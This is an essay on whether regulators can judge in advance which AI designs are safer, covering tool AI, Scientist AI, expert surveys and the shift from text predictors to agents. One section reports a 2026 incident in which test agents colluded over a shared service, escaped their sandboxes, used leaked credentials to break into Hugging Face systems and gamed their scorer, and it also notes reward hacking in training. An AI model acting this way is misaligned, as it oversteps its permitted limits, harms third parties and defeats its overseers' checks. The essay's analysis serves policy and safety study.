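# Can regulators know in advance which AI designs are safer?

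## What a regulator would have to know

Some researchers hold that certain ways of building and training artificial intelligence (AI) systems are safer than others from the outset, before anyone has watched a particular system at work. A government that accepted this could favour the safer kind through lighter licensing, public money or a ban on the alternatives. To do that well, officials would have to know which kind is safer while the people who build these systems still disagree about it.

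Suppose an agency that regulates an electricity grid has to assess AI systems from two rival suppliers. Both systems forecast demand and equipment faults. The first shows its forecasts to an engineer, who decides what to switch, while the second does the switching itself without consulting anyone. The first supplier asks for quicker approval, arguing that a system that only predicts cannot do any damage by itself. That may be true, but the agency's decision will also cover more capable versions of both systems that nobody has built yet.

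The forecaster belongs to a family of designs that researchers call non-agentic. An agent here is a system that chooses and carries out a series of actions towards a goal. A 2012 proposal for "tool AI" described systems that advise people and leave action to them. Scientist AI, a more recent design for a pure predictor, goes further and is meant to have no goals about the world at all. Interpretable designs are intended to let people see why a system produces its outputs, either because researchers have learned to read the insides of an ordinary model or because its builders made it readable from the start. Verifiable designs come with a computer-checked mathematical proof that the system stays within stated limits. The proof needs a precise statement of which outcomes are acceptable and a description of how actions affect the world.

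"Design" here has to include more than the layout of the neural network, which is what engineers often mean by "architecture". An inspector who looked only at the layout might be unable to tell the two grid products apart, because both could contain the same network. The switcher differs from the forecaster in having ordinary program code around the network (a scaffold) that calls it repeatedly and passes its output to other software, and in having permission to operate the switches. The inspector would also miss differences in training. A network trained only to predict the next sensor reading may behave quite differently from one with the same layout that was then trained further on rewards for keeping the lights on.

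### Scattered, late and missing knowledge

The economist Friedrich Hayek, writing against central planning, gave the classic reason to doubt that officials can make such decisions well. He argued in *The Use of Knowledge in Society* (1945) that the facts a good plan depends on are never all in one place. People hold them in incomplete and often contradictory pieces. A shipper knows which steamers sail half empty, and an estate agent knows which openings will be gone next week. Statistics do not solve the planner's problem, because whoever compiles them has to lump together things that differ in the details that matter. Hayek wanted to leave such decisions to the "man on the spot", who could learn from prices the little he needs to know about everyone else. When tin becomes scarce, its price rises, and users economise without knowing why.

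Part of the agency's problem is that it lacks this kind of local knowledge. The people on site know, or will know first, which grid operators will wire the forecaster to their switches anyway and which engineers will stop reading the forecasts and simply approve them. Hayek's remedy, the price system, works less well here because the price of an AI system carries little information about damage to strangers. In *Social Control of Technological Risks*, Parson, a scholar of technology and law, describes this pattern as typical of innovations, whose benefits tend to be immediate and private while their harms are delayed and collective.

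Hayek also conceded that a body of well-chosen experts may be the best judge of scientific knowledge, as opposed to knowledge of time and place, though he added that this only shifts the difficulty to choosing the experts. Whether a predictor stays free of goals as it grows more capable is a scientific question, so the agency could in principle judge it as well as anyone, provided it knew whom to ask.

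David Collingridge argued in *The Social Control of Technology* (1980) that people can easily change a technology early in its life, but do not yet know enough about its harmful effects to justify doing so. By the time they do, change has become slow and expensive. Croy (1996), in *Collingridge and the Control of Educational Computer Technology*, retells Collingridge's example of the motor car. In 1908 a government could easily have altered the car's design and use, but nobody could have foreseen smog or the trouble with leaded petrol. Today the smog is well known, but whole economies depend on cars.

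Collingridge advised favoring decisions that are easy to correct, where mistakes can be discovered quickly and undone cheaply. Croy objects that ease of correction costs money, and that someone must estimate how much of it is worth buying. If nobody in 1908 could foresee air pollution, nobody could judge how much to spend on monitoring it either. The advice therefore relies on some of the foresight that Collingridge said was unavailable. When very little is known, Croy suggests pursuing several lines of development, making sure that some are easy to correct, and narrowing the set as predictions begin to succeed. On that view, an agency that picks the forecaster early and drives the other product off the market loses a comparison it might have learned from.

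Both arguments assume that somebody has the missing knowledge, or that ordinary experience will supply it. With AI, the developers lack it too. Orgad, Barez and colleagues (2026) write in *Interpretability Can Be Actionable* that developers improve their models largely by trial and error, and that what works in one setting may not carry over to larger models or new domains. Developers still try to make models behave as intended through further training and the choice of data, with little understanding of the underlying mechanism. As interpretability researchers, Orgad and colleagues have an interest in saying that the field needs more understanding, but they also concede that their own discipline has had little practical effect so far, which makes it less likely that they are simply promoting it.

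The knowledge problem is the difficulty a central authority has in getting knowledge in time when it is dispersed or does not yet exist. An agency can demand disclosure of dispersed knowledge. But if it ordered both grid suppliers to hand over every document they own, it still would not learn whether the next forecaster will remain only a forecaster, because no one at either company will know until someone runs the experiments.

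### Four questions

An agency that wants to favour a design needs an answer to each of these:

1. Can an inspector recognise the property that is supposed to make the design safer?
2. Does the property reduce harm?
3. Does it hold as systems grow more capable?
4. Does it survive what users and competitors do to the system?

A design can do well on one test and badly on another. The grid forecaster passes the recognition test on the day of inspection because the inspector looks for a connection to the switches and finds none. A month later, a technician writes a short script that reads each forecast and throws the switch. The forecaster is now connected to the switches and has lost the property, although the supplier changed nothing.

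Competition can undo a design's safety benefits as thoroughly as users can. *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective* (2025) compares safety techniques by the ways each could fail, and finds that Scientist AI has among the fewest. This is favourable but rough evidence about harm, since one grave failure can outweigh several small ones. The same comparison gives Scientist AI a high "safety tax", the extra cost of choosing the safe option. Private laboratories are unlikely to accept that cost for fear of falling behind, and the design cannot prevent accidents if nobody adopts it.

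The question about growing capability is the hard one for an agency that must decide quickly. The agency can at least observe users' habits and market pressures now. To draw conclusions about future systems from tests on current ones, it needs a theory of what changes with scale, and trial and error has not produced much theory.

### Oak doors and thirty-minute doors

Even with good answers, the agency must choose what kind of rule to write. To keep fire out of the stairwell in a block of flats, a building code could require a solid oak door five centimetres thick, or it could allow any door that holds back a fire for thirty minutes. The oak requirement is a design rule, which prescribes how to build something. The thirty-minute requirement is a performance rule, which sets a result and leaves the method open.

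Anyone with a ruler can enforce a rule that fire doors be made of oak of a set thickness, and builders know beforehand that their doors will pass. But the rule fixes in place what its drafters believed about oak when they wrote it, and it excludes a steel door that is thinner and better. A rule that doors must withstand fire for thirty minutes allows the steel door, but someone has to have a furnace to test it in, and someone has to have shown that half an hour in the furnace resembles a real fire on a staircase.

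A rule favouring AI systems that only predict is an oak rule. Its drafters need answers to all four questions before they write it, because it doesn't require anyone to measure results afterwards. A limit on the blackouts a grid system may cause is closer to the thirty-minute rule, and regulators can write it with less theory about how the system works inside. They still need a test, though, and it is hard to build one for an accident that might happen once in twenty years. A performance rule therefore changes what regulators have to know, often for the better, but they must still know how to test for the harm.

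Design rules are particularly weak in how they define what they cover. Parson groups AI with nanotechnology and synthetic biology as technologies whose names each cover very different activities with very different risks. A law that uses such a name to define its scope tends to cover harmless activities and miss dangerous ones. Small technical advances can also put work outside the law's scope, as happened with clumsy legislative bans on cloning and stem-cell research.

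### What AI researchers disagree about

If the agency follows Hayek's concession and turns to experts, it will find them divided on the designs it is asking about. *Expert Survey* (O'Brien, Dolan and colleagues, 2025) provides the most detailed evidence. It invited 515 researchers and received ratings from 53 between December 2024 and March 2025. Respondents picked the fields they knew and rated research areas from a list of 105, using a five-point scale from "strongly disagree" to "strongly agree". The statement on importance was that solving an area's core problems and applying the solutions "would significantly reduce the risk of severe harm", defined as more than 100 deaths or $10 billion in economic impact. The statement on tractability was that about $10 million over two years would bring significant, measurable advances.

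The table gives the average rating for five of the areas, with the variance (a measure of how much the answers differed) and the number of raters in brackets.

| Research area | Importance | Tractability |
|---|---|---|
| Building verifiable and robust AI architectures | 3.92 (2.63; 12) | 3.33 (2.97; 12) |
| Feature and circuit analysis | 3.43 (2.95; 7) | 3.17 (2.17; 6) |
| Interpretability foundations | 3.38 (2.55; 8) | 3.43 (1.29; 7) |
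| Validating and applying interpretability methods | 4.38 (0.55; 8) | 4.00 (0.33; 7) |
| Oversight and monitoring of language-model agents | 4.67 (0.50; 9) | 4.22 (0.44; 9) |

Verifiable architectures divided the respondents more than any other area. The twelve ratings had a mean of 3.92 and a variance of 2.63, whereas answers spread evenly over a five-point scale have a variance of about 2. Only two sets of whole-number answers fit those figures. In both, seven or eight people strongly agreed that success would cut severe harm, three or four disagreed, and nobody was neutral. Feature and circuit analysis, which tries to trace which internal parts of a model do what, produced the second most disagreement.

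These groups are tiny, and O'Brien and colleagues call the results directional. The wording also limits what an agency can learn from the ratings. The item on architectures combined world models for safe planning with "Bayesian oracles", systems that estimate probabilities and leave action to others, so a respondent who believed in only one of them could not say so. The importance statement was also worded as if people would apply the solutions, so it left out the question of what competitors do.

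Experts also disagree about a more basic question, what sort of thing advanced AI will be. For a broader survey, *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, Field (2025) emailed 1,090 people with experience in machine learning, most of them authors at a leading conference, and 111 replied. Of these, 37% agreed that "Future AIs will be tools without their own goals or drives", while 51% agreed that "Self-preservation and control drives will spontaneously emerge in sufficiently advanced AIs". The answers tended to cluster into two outlooks, AI as a controllable tool and AI as an uncontrollable agent. Someone with the first outlook would see little need for a specially non-agentic design, because they wouldn't expect ordinary AI to acquire goals.

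Safety researchers, academics and people in industry answered Field's survey differently. On the statement "We can always just turn off our AIs if they behave badly", where 1 means strong disagreement and 5 strong agreement, safety researchers averaged 1.29, people in industry 2.71 and academics 2.93. On whether future AIs will be tools without goals, the averages were 2.57 for safety researchers, 3.09 for academics and 3.50 for industry. The exact figures deserve little weight, because safety researchers made up only about 9% of the sample, or about ten people, most of them from a single fellowship programme in Cambridge. Still, if an agency drew its advisory panel from one of these groups, that choice would probably determine part of its answer.

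Doubts about interpretability are older. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Sandkühler et al., 2024) reports an October 2023 survey of 2,778 researchers who had published at leading AI venues. One question was whether, with typical leading systems in 2028, it would be "possible for users to know the true reasons for systems making a particular choice". Of the 912 people who answered, 20% gave this better than even odds.

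In 2026 the research group Compassion Aligned Machine Learning (CaML) asked about a harder case, using the statement "Deceptive AIs will be able to hide unwanted behaviours from mechanistic interpretability tools". These tools trace a model's internal workings. According to CaML's *What is the alignment community thinking*, 84% of voters on the Effective Altruism Forum agreed with the statement. A panel of 14 researchers was much less sure, with an average of +0.4 on a scale from −5 to +5 and a standard deviation of 2.6. Many of the panellists specialise in animal welfare or extreme suffering, so they don't represent the field well.

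People who share most of their premises also disagree. The *Survey of AI safety leaders on x-risk, AGI timelines*, from February 2026, covers 59 people who attended a meeting on existential risk. Some commenters complained that the organisers had invited like-minded people, but the attendees' papers still left open how well the work of making AI behave as intended is going, and whether handing that work to AI systems is a real strategy or only a hope.

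It would be a mistake to conclude that nothing can be known about safer designs. Some of the division reflects unequal acquaintance with the arguments. In Field's sample, 63% had never heard of "instrumental convergence" or knew only the name. It is the idea that advanced systems with quite different goals would tend to pursue the same sub-goals, such as staying switched on, and it is one of the main reasons for wanting a system without goals. When most of the raters have not met an argument, their split says little about its quality. (It does not vindicate the minority who have met it, either. People who already worry about AI are the ones likely to read up on it.)

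Some of the disagreement is also about conditions. One of CaML's panellists thought that models would learn to evade interpretability tools only under strong training pressure, or with great influence over training, while another expected a permanent arms race. Their dispute is partly about the effects of training a model in a certain way, which experiments can address. The table also suggests that people can disagree about whether a method will succeed but largely agree on how to find out. Raters split over circuit analysis and the foundations of interpretability, but most agreed that checking whether interpretability methods work is both important and feasible.

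There are precedents for acting before experts agree on a risk. When biologists first learned to recombine DNA in the early 1970s, experts disagreed about whether an escaped organism could cause a catastrophe. Research paused while they assessed the risk, then resumed under tighter laboratory rules. Parson counts this among the successes of risk control but acknowledges that it may have been luck.

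Croy points out that nobody could foresee much about the automobile in 1908, but forecasts about the electric car in 1990 were far better because so much about it was already familiar. Most technologies lie between those two cases. Where an AI design lies depends on the evidence for that design, and may differ for each of the four questions.

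## Tool AI: a 2012 proposal and what happened to it

Tool AI is the easiest of these designs to judge in hindsight. Since 2012, its advocates and critics have argued about whether advanced AI would, or should, only give advice. In that debate they predicted what people would build, and we can now compare those predictions with the products on sale.

### Google Maps as a model for AI

In 2012 Holden Karnofsky, co-executive director of the charity evaluator GiveWell, assessed the Singularity Institute, which hoped to make superhuman AI safe by working out the right goals to give it. In *Thoughts on the Singularity Institute (SI)* (Karnofsky, 2012), he objected that the institute had overlooked a safer kind of machine.

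Karnofsky's example was Google Maps, which considers several routes, scores each for distance and traffic, and displays the best. The user can follow, adjust or ignore it. In his account, such a program first calculates which action would score highest on some measure, using a fixed set of data, and then summarises the calculation for a person. An agent does the same calculation but then carries out the action. If programmers can separate the two steps, they can write the summary and leave out the execution. Karnofsky saw no reason to expect such a program to trick anyone, because it contains no instruction to bring about a result in the world. He thought it "ought to be our default picture" of advanced AI, since practically all software could run this way and most of it did.

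He also considered the objection that people would build agents anyway, to gain power before their rivals. He answered that the world would then need security measures to stop people from launching unsafe agents, and that theories about good goals would be of little use against someone already ignoring ordinary caution.

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a researcher at the institute, replied in *Reply to Holden on 'Tool AI'* (2012) that the plan was simple to state in English but not to program. He examined a short program that Karnofsky had sketched, which predicts the outcome of every possible action, picks the best one and reports it. Nobody knew how to build four of its parts: those that understand what the user wants, predict consequences, search for plans when there are far too many to try, and explain the chosen plan. The explanation worried him as much as the rest, because a chess computer can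 justify a pawn move only by producing billions of positions, and if a system proposes a DNA sequence to cure cancer, there may be nobody who can check the claim. If the designers scored the program's reports by how happy the reader ends up, the scoring would favour reports that persuade people to take drugs.

Yudkowsky also disputed that software naturally makes suggestions rather than acting on its own. Cars apply stability control without asking the driver, and trading programs place orders in microseconds. He thought AI researchers mostly kept people involved where machines could not yet do the work alone.

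The essayist Gwern Branwen, in *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs*, turned this into a prediction and gave two arguments for it. The first is economic. If a human overseer accounts for a share *h* of the time each decision takes, even an infinitely fast machine can speed up the process by a factor of at most 1/*h*. An overseer who accounts for half the delay therefore limits a trading program to twice its present speed, while a competitor without an overseer has no such limit. The human also contributes less as machines improve. In "advanced chess", where people play with computer help, the humans at first chose most of the moves. By about 2007, games were increasingly decided by human mistakes, some as trivial as a misplaced click.

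Gwern's second argument is that agents will also be better at answering questions. An agent can do whatever a tool does by refraining from acting. Unlike a tool, it can also choose which data to study next, how long to compute and when to consult outside software. These choices will often get it better answers with less work, just as researchers who check a trial's results as they come in can often stop it early.

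This argument uses the word "agent" very broadly. One of Gwern's examples is attention, which lets a network give some parts of its input more weight than others. Ordinary text predictors use attention, and it gives them no power over anything outside themselves. The argument is more persuasive for a regulator when the choice is to search the web or run a program, because those choices affect things outside the network.

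*Tools want to become agents* raises a problem with the advice a tool AI gives. If its owner asks a capable tool for the best plan that uses the owner's resources, the tool may be the most valuable of those resources. The best plan could then be to run it as an agent.

The engineer Eric Drexler proposed a less stark choice in *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019). He expected AI to develop as a large collection of services, each doing a bounded task such as translating a document or designing a component. Some would help build new services. Together, the services could do whatever a single all-purpose agent could, without any one system having long-range plans of its own. Some services would act in the world, but within limits on task, time and budget. Drexler thought developers could prevent the systems from colluding by making them different from one another and restricting contact between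 them.

### How text predictors became agents

GPT-3, which OpenAI released in 2020, came close to being a pure tool in Karnofsky's sense. OpenAI had trained it to predict the next piece of text in documents gathered mostly from the web. When a user typed some text, the model returned a guess at how the text would continue and did nothing else.

But the people who wrote those documents make plans and pursue aims. Gwern had thought the possibility of dangerous planning arising inside a tool was mostly theoretical, until he saw how well GPT-3, which had learned only to predict text, imitated agents. Within weeks of OpenAI opening the model to outside developers, someone had connected it to a command line and tried to make it work by itself.

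Developers then changed the design in stages. A model trained only to predict text may respond to a question with more questions, because lists of questions are common on the web. From about 2022, companies trained their models further on examples of good answers and on people's ratings of competing answers, which produced systems that did what users asked. ChatGPT, released in November 2022, became very popular and was still a tool in Karnofsky's sense.

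The scaffold came into wide use in the spring of 2023, when hobbyists shared programs such as AutoGPT. The idea fits in a few lines of code, in which `ask_model` sends a question to an ordinary question-answering model and returns its answer, and `run` executes a command on a computer.

```
goal  = "Find out why the shop's website is down and fix it."
notes = ""

repeat:
    command = ask_model("Goal: " + goal +
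                        " Results so far: " + notes +
                        " What command should be typed next?" +
                        " Answer FINISHED if the goal is met.")
    if command is "FINISHED": stop
    result = run(command)
    notes  = notes + command + result
```

The model's first answer is a command that displays recent errors. The program runs it and adds the result, a full disk, to the notes. The second question includes this result, and the model's answer is a command that lists the largest files, most of which are in a folder called "old". The third answer is a command to delete the folder. The program runs it, the website comes back, and the model's next answer is "FINISHED". If "old" held the only copy of last year's orders, the shop has lost them.

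Nobody retrained the model, and it only gave four answers about what to type next. The goal, the memory and the power to act are in the rest of the program. If the owner changes `run` to `show` and types the commands by hand, the system becomes Karnofsky's tool again, and someone might look inside the folder first. Programmers can easily separate calculating from executing, which Karnofsky counted in favour of his proposal. But joining them is just as easy, so anyone who has the tool can turn it into an agent in an afternoon, as the technician did with the grid forecaster.

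The early scaffolds worked badly. Models lost track of the job or repeated the same failed step, since little in their training had rewarded them for finishing anything long. Developers responded by training models to request a search or a calculation in a fixed format that other software could execute reliably. From about 2024 they also made heavy use of reinforcement learning on longer tasks. A model attempts a task many times while a program carries out its actions, a checker scores the results, and training makes the choices in the successful attempts more likely. The tendency to keep working towards a result is then partly in the network as well as in the loop around it. (Scientist AI is meant to avoid this.)

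*Aren't AIs just tools?*, on the companion website to the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, concludes that AIs tend to become more driven as developers train them to be more effective, whether or not the developers want this. The history only partly supports this conclusion. As the same page points out, developers wanted agents because their customers did, so they were not trying and failing to make docile tools.

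By the autumn of 2026 the loop was a consumer product. Meta launched an agent called Muse in the United States on 8 September. Muse can fill out forms, negotiate on a user's behalf, and keep working by itself on a goal the user has shared (Ortutay, 2026, *Meta launches personal AI agent, Muse, emphasizes safety and privacy*). More than 10 million people in the United States and Canada set up accounts within a month and a half (CNA, 2026, *Meta puts Muse agent at heart of AI strategy*). Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, expects Muse to bring in more revenue per user than the company's apps do (Bell, 2026, *Mark Zuckerberg says Meta is 'entering a new phase' with Muse*).

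OpenAI introduced its own agents, Dots, the same month. At first only subscribers to an expensive plan could use them. Chief executive Sam Altman told Ortiz (*Dots opens up*, 2026) that this was because they need a lot of computing power. On 2 December OpenAI extended them to a cheaper plan. *OpenAI ramps up fight with Meta Muse* (Forlini, 2026) describes this as part of a contest between OpenAI and Meta.

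Gwern's economic argument and Yudkowsky's remark about software that acts without asking have both proved to be good forecasts. Karnofsky's default picture matched the first widely used chatbots but not what companies went on to build. Drexler's expectations were partly right, because people do assemble systems from many parts, but they often use the same general model in most of them.

Some of tool mode has survived, though. In an example from OpenAI's *Bringing dots to more people in ChatGPT*, a dot finds that a television its owner recently bought is now $300 cheaper, checks the shop's price-match policy, and starts a refund request once the owner approves. Purchases inside ChatGPT also need the user's approval. So far, competition has not removed the human from decisions about money. Sales figures cannot settle Karnofsky's other claim, that tools are safer than agents.

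### The Hugging Face break-in

In July 2026 a group of OpenAI's agents left a test and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. There are two detailed accounts, both published on 26 August. OpenAI wrote one, and two staff members of METR, a group that evaluates AI systems, wrote the other with the chief scientist of Redwood Research, a safety laboratory.

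To measure how well its models could attack software, OpenAI relaxed its usual safeguards and ran the models in sandboxes, which are isolated virtual computers that carry out the actions a model chooses (OpenAI, *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead*, 2026). In the test, called ExploitGym, an agent must break into a program through a particular flaw and bring back a hidden string of characters as proof. Of the 898 tasks, 198 had never been solved by any OpenAI model. Most of the trouble came from agents running an unreleased research model, which OpenAI had trained to be persistent and to collaborate.

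Stuck agents found that they could leave messages for one another in a shared service meant for installing software. They used weaknesses in the same service to reach the internet, where they found login credentials that Hugging Face users had accidentally exposed. Between 11 and 13 July, they took over parts of Hugging Face's production systems. According to OpenAI's technical report, agents ran their own code on 41 Hugging Face servers and downloaded four private code repositories.

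People at OpenAI had seen some of the warning signs. On 27 June, responders traced suspicious network activity to an earlier run of the same test, and the staff on call advised that there was no need to stop it. An alert on 19 July, three days after Hugging Face announced the break-in, led OpenAI to the full story.

Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026), in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, found that about 1,200 agents had used the message board, although OpenAI meant each to work alone. They exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 took part in the attack. Some ran experiments to help the others, even though this was likely to make them fail their own task. Many noted in their written reasoning that the attack was out of bounds and joined anyway.

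OpenAI describes the agents as looking for solutions to copy, while Wijk and colleagues think they were mainly trying to learn how the automatic scorer worked. Within hours of setting up the board, agents had worked out how to calculate the hidden strings without breaking into anything, but they expected the scorer to check how they had obtained them. OpenAI's version made no such check, so they could have passed by submitting what they already had.

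The numbers in the independent account are more reliable than its conclusions about motives. Wijk and colleagues had six days on OpenAI's premises, OpenAI could redact non-public information, and their investigation did not cover how training had produced the behaviour. They also had far too much material to read, so they relied on agents running GPT-5.6 Sol to analyse it. GPT-5.6 Sol was one of the two models that had taken part in the attack, and they say they cannot rule out that it misled them.

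Even so, the incident shows fairly concretely what agency adds. If someone gives the same model an impossible task as a question, and no program runs its answers, the result is a wrong answer. The break-in took thousands of steps, many of which depended on the results of earlier ones. According to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident METR urges independent root cause investigations*, Hugging Face counted roughly 17,600 automated actions over two and a half days. That is about one every twelve seconds. A person assigned to approve each action would have slowed the attack drastically or stopped reading what they approved.

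Training also contributed. In one training task, an agent had to recreate software without seeing the original. It got into the place where the original was stored, copied it, and received a reward for doing so. OpenAI found that this sort of cheating increased over the training runs that led to the research model. During the test, agents were more likely to join the message board when they could reason at greater length. A system that had only learned to predict text would have had neither this training nor the means to act.

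The incident does not show how often Dots or Muse will break into other systems, because the conditions were unusual. The research model was a prototype, many of the tasks were probably impossible, and the product safeguards were off. When OpenAI repeated the test with the instructions and surrounding software it uses in its products, attempts to compromise other systems could fall to less than 1% of the earlier rate. These experiments are preliminary, and OpenAI has the most to gain from the answer. If the results are right, the code around a model can greatly change its behaviour, and a regulator who classifies the model alone will miss most of what makes it safe or unsafe.

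The incident is also difficult to interpret as a test of Drexler's recommendations. Each agent had one bounded task and a limited budget, much as he recommended. But his two protections against collusion were missing. About 95% of the agents involved were copies of the same model, and a shared service connected them.

### A rule written in 2020

Suppose a regulator had read Karnofsky in 2020, looked at GPT-3, and decided to favour systems trained to predict text. These systems would get quick approval and face few further requirements because they were non-agentic.

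The regulator could easily have recognised the property, since a developer could show how it had trained the network. Instruction training would have made the rule harder to apply in 2022. If the rule covered only systems trained purely to predict, the models behind ChatGPT would have lost their favoured status. Developers use the same sort of further training to teach models to refuse dangerous requests, so a strict rule would have rewarded companies for leaving out that safety training. If officials had instead accepted instruction training as a refinement, they would have needed a reason to reject the next one. Reinforcement learning on long tasks followed a few refinements later, and it is hard to say at which step the predictor became an agent.

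Neither version of the rule would have covered scaffolds, because the companies seeking approval often didn't write them and the model inside was the approved one. The rule would probably have given predictors a regulatory advantage, which they would have kept when they became the main component of agents a couple of years later.

It might also have made the eventual change more abrupt. *LLMs as a planning overhang* warns that a policy of promoting language models as harmless tools while restricting agents could build up a stock of planning ability for later agents to use. It proposes speeding up work on agents and slowing down work on tools instead. That advice depends on the premise that people will build agents whatever governments do.

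The record since 2012 does not establish this premise. It shows strong commercial pressure towards agents, but no general legal limit on agency applied when Dots and Muse reached the market, so nobody knows whether one would have worked. Haulage firms would make more money if their drivers could work twenty hours a day, but the law limits drivers' hours, and the limits work tolerably well because a recorder in the cab lets inspectors check them. Gwern concedes that regulation or fear of rare disasters "may slow or stop" the adoption of agents, but insists that the pressure will remain. Karnofsky also had something like a limit in mind when he called for security measures against people who launch unsafe agents. Such measures would restrict what people do with AI, which is different from favouring one kind of network.

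Whether a limit on agency would work depends a good deal on who is running the loop. A regulator can easily find Muse, which has millions of accounts and a large company behind it, and could require a person's approval for whole classes of action. It would have much more trouble finding a ten-line program on somebody's own computer, and such programs become more dangerous as downloadable models improve. The agents that attacked Hugging Face were running on a company's research computers, and most used a model that OpenAI never intended to sell. A rule about products would not have covered them, so a limit on agency would also have to cover training and testing, where an inspector can see only what the company records and agrees to share.

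## Scientist AI: a predictor designed to have no goals

Karnofsky's tool AI restricted what a program does with the results of its calculations. Developers could still train the network inside it however they liked, and they later trained networks to persist at long tasks. Scientist AI restricts the training. The computer scientist Yoshua Bengio and his colleagues want to build a network that can predict what agents, including dangerous ones, will do without learning goals of its own.

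*Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2025) describes the Scientist AI plan in words. *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, 2026) gives a mathematical argument about the plan's central part, the predictor. LawZero, a Montréal nonprofit whose scientific director is Bengio, released the second paper in July 2026.

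The 2025 paper divides agency into intelligence, goals and "affordances", the range of things a system can do. Bengio and colleagues think an AI needs all three to pose the dangers they describe. They keep the intelligence, try to remove the goals, and limit the system's actions to reporting probabilities as a second safeguard. By their definition, a chess program has a goal because it prefers winning to losing, but a network that only learns how likely things are has none.

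Under that definition, a network that merely grades chess moves has no goal either, yet anyone who always plays its top-graded move has a strong chess program. The 2025 paper accepts that how people use the predictor matters. A user could turn Scientist AI into an agent by repeatedly asking what an agent would do next and carrying out the answers, much as the scaffolds of 2023 did with language models. The claim for the design is only that the predictor will not add hidden goals of its own.

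### Recording who said what

Language models learn from text that people wrote, some of it to persuade, sell or deceive, so a model that imitates this text well may also pick up the writers' aims. Bengio and colleagues want to change the data before training, in a step they call contextualisation.

This step turns every source into one of two kinds of record. A factual record holds a direct measurement, the output of a program or a proved statement. Everything else becomes a "communication act", which records that a certain source said something at a certain time. For example, if a Flat Earth Society page states that the Earth is accelerating upwards, the dataset records that the society said this in 2025. In *The Scientist AI*, Fornasiere, Richardson and colleagues (2026) imagine someone flooding the internet with the sentence "the Earth is flat". An ordinary model would start to repeat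 the claim, while a model trained on contextualised data would learn more about the people who make it.

The network must still learn to answer questions about the shape of the Earth, as well as questions about what people say. The design therefore includes a second component, the Explainer, which proposes possible causes for each record. Whenever a record states that someone claimed x, the Explainer must include "x is true" among the possible causes. The predictor assigns a probability to "x is true", and training adjusts the predictor according to how well the proposed causes account for the data. The network is thus trained to judge facts even in fields where almost all the evidence consists of people's claims.

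The probabilities should approach a Bayesian posterior, which is the degree of belief that results from updating an initial belief (the prior) on the evidence by the rules of probability. In an invented example from the electricity grid, nine in ten transformers of a certain type are sound, so the odds that one is sound are 9 to 1. The manufacturer's brochure describes this transformer as sound, but manufacturers say that of every sound transformer and of 90% of faulty ones, so the brochure moves the odds only to 10 to 1. An engineer then takes a temperature reading that is 16 times as likely in a faulty transformer as in a sound one. The odds become 10 to 16, which is a 62% chance of a fault.

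For the predictor, the evidence is the whole contextualised dataset, *D*. If *P*₀ is the prior, the right answer to question *y* in context *x* is

```
P(y | x)  =  P₀(y | x, D)
```

The prior favours simple explanations. In the 2025 version, each extra bit needed to write down a theory halves its starting probability, so ten extra bits make it 1,024 times less likely. The posterior averages over all the theories that still fit. If two theories explain the data equally well and only one predicts that a drug is poisonous, the answer reflects that risk, whereas an ordinary network might settle by accident on the theory that predicts the drug is harmless.

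No computer can calculate this posterior exactly for questions about the whole world, so a neural network, *Q*, approximates it. Training reduces an error measure, *J*, which is zero only if all the network's answers equal the posterior. Such answers can still be wrong, but Bengio and colleagues call them honest in the limited sense that they depend on the prior and the data, not on any effects the answers might have.

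The formal paper lists what contextualisation must achieve but provides no algorithm for it. Sorting statements into the two categories may be harder than it seems. LawZero's *The Case for Scientist AI* gives "smoking increases the risk of lung cancer" as an example of a factual statement. But the same page reserves factual records for measurements, program outputs and mathematical proofs, and the link between smoking and cancer is an inference from many studies. Somebody will have to decide many cases like this one, and the predictor will treat as true whatever they record as fact.

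### Training that ignores consequences

A forecaster who can influence an event can make their own forecast come true. LawZero's example is a footballer playing for Brazil in the World Cup who predicts that Brazil will lose and then throws the game. An AI predictor would be in a similar position if its developers released its forecasts, waited to see what happened and rewarded it for accuracy.

The design therefore requires "consequence invariance", which means that training never rewards or penalises the predictor for the effects of its answers. For example, training may penalise the predictor for misjudging the probability of an accident, but not for causing one. The developers fix the dataset before training starts. They may not use reinforcement learning on real-world outcomes or choose between saved versions of the network by how well each did after release. If they later observe what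 an answer caused, they can add that observation as an ordinary record to the dataset for a new training run.

Bengio and colleagues also give a mathematical version. Imagine relabelling future events in any way that leaves the past alone and swaps only possibilities that the prior treats as equally likely. Call the relabelling σ. A predictor is consequence-invariant if, for every such σ,

```
Q(y | x)  =  Q(σy | σx)
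```

so that it has no favourites among futures that differ only in their labels. The exact posterior has this property. A half-trained network will usually lack it, so the requirement applies to the training process, which must treat a predictor and its relabelled twin alike.

In one of the paper's examples, a marker moves one step left or right along a line each turn, and the forecasts affect where it goes. If the predictor gives any probability between 25% and 75% for a step to the right, that becomes the true probability. Every such forecast is accurate, so a predictor required only to be accurate could steer the marker to position 7 by favouring right whenever the marker is below 7 and left whenever it is above. Invariance rules this out because left and right are mirror images, so a predictor that pulls towards 7 on one side has to pull equally towards −7 on the other.

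In the same example, invariance still allows a steady pull towards zero, because that pull is its own mirror image. Bengio and colleagues add that the strength of the protection depends on how many such symmetries exist for a given event, which they do not analyse. A blackout, for example, has no obvious mirror image.

Forecasts can also change what they describe without anyone intending it. For example, a published forecast that a bank has a 5% chance of failing might be correct because customers stay calm, while a published forecast of 90% might be correct because it starts a run. The predictor has no basis for preferring either. In the 2026 design, the scaffold chooses between them using written criteria, such as preferring the answer with less predicted harm. The choice still influences what happens to the bank, but people can read the rule behind it.

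The 2025 paper also suggested asking what would happen if nobody ever saw the answer. This removes the answer's influence on the outcome, but the forecast may be wrong once people read it. Fornasiere and colleagues propose asking how likely an event would be if the system gave a particular answer, though they write that evaluating such questions accurately "remains an open problem".

### The guardrail

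A disinterested predictor would answer a poisoner's questions as accurately as anyone else's. So before releasing an answer, the scaffold uses the predictor to estimate how likely a harm chosen by people is if the answer is released and if it is withheld. If releasing the answer raises the log-odds (the logarithm of the odds) of that harm by a set threshold or more, the scaffold returns "noprediction" instead.

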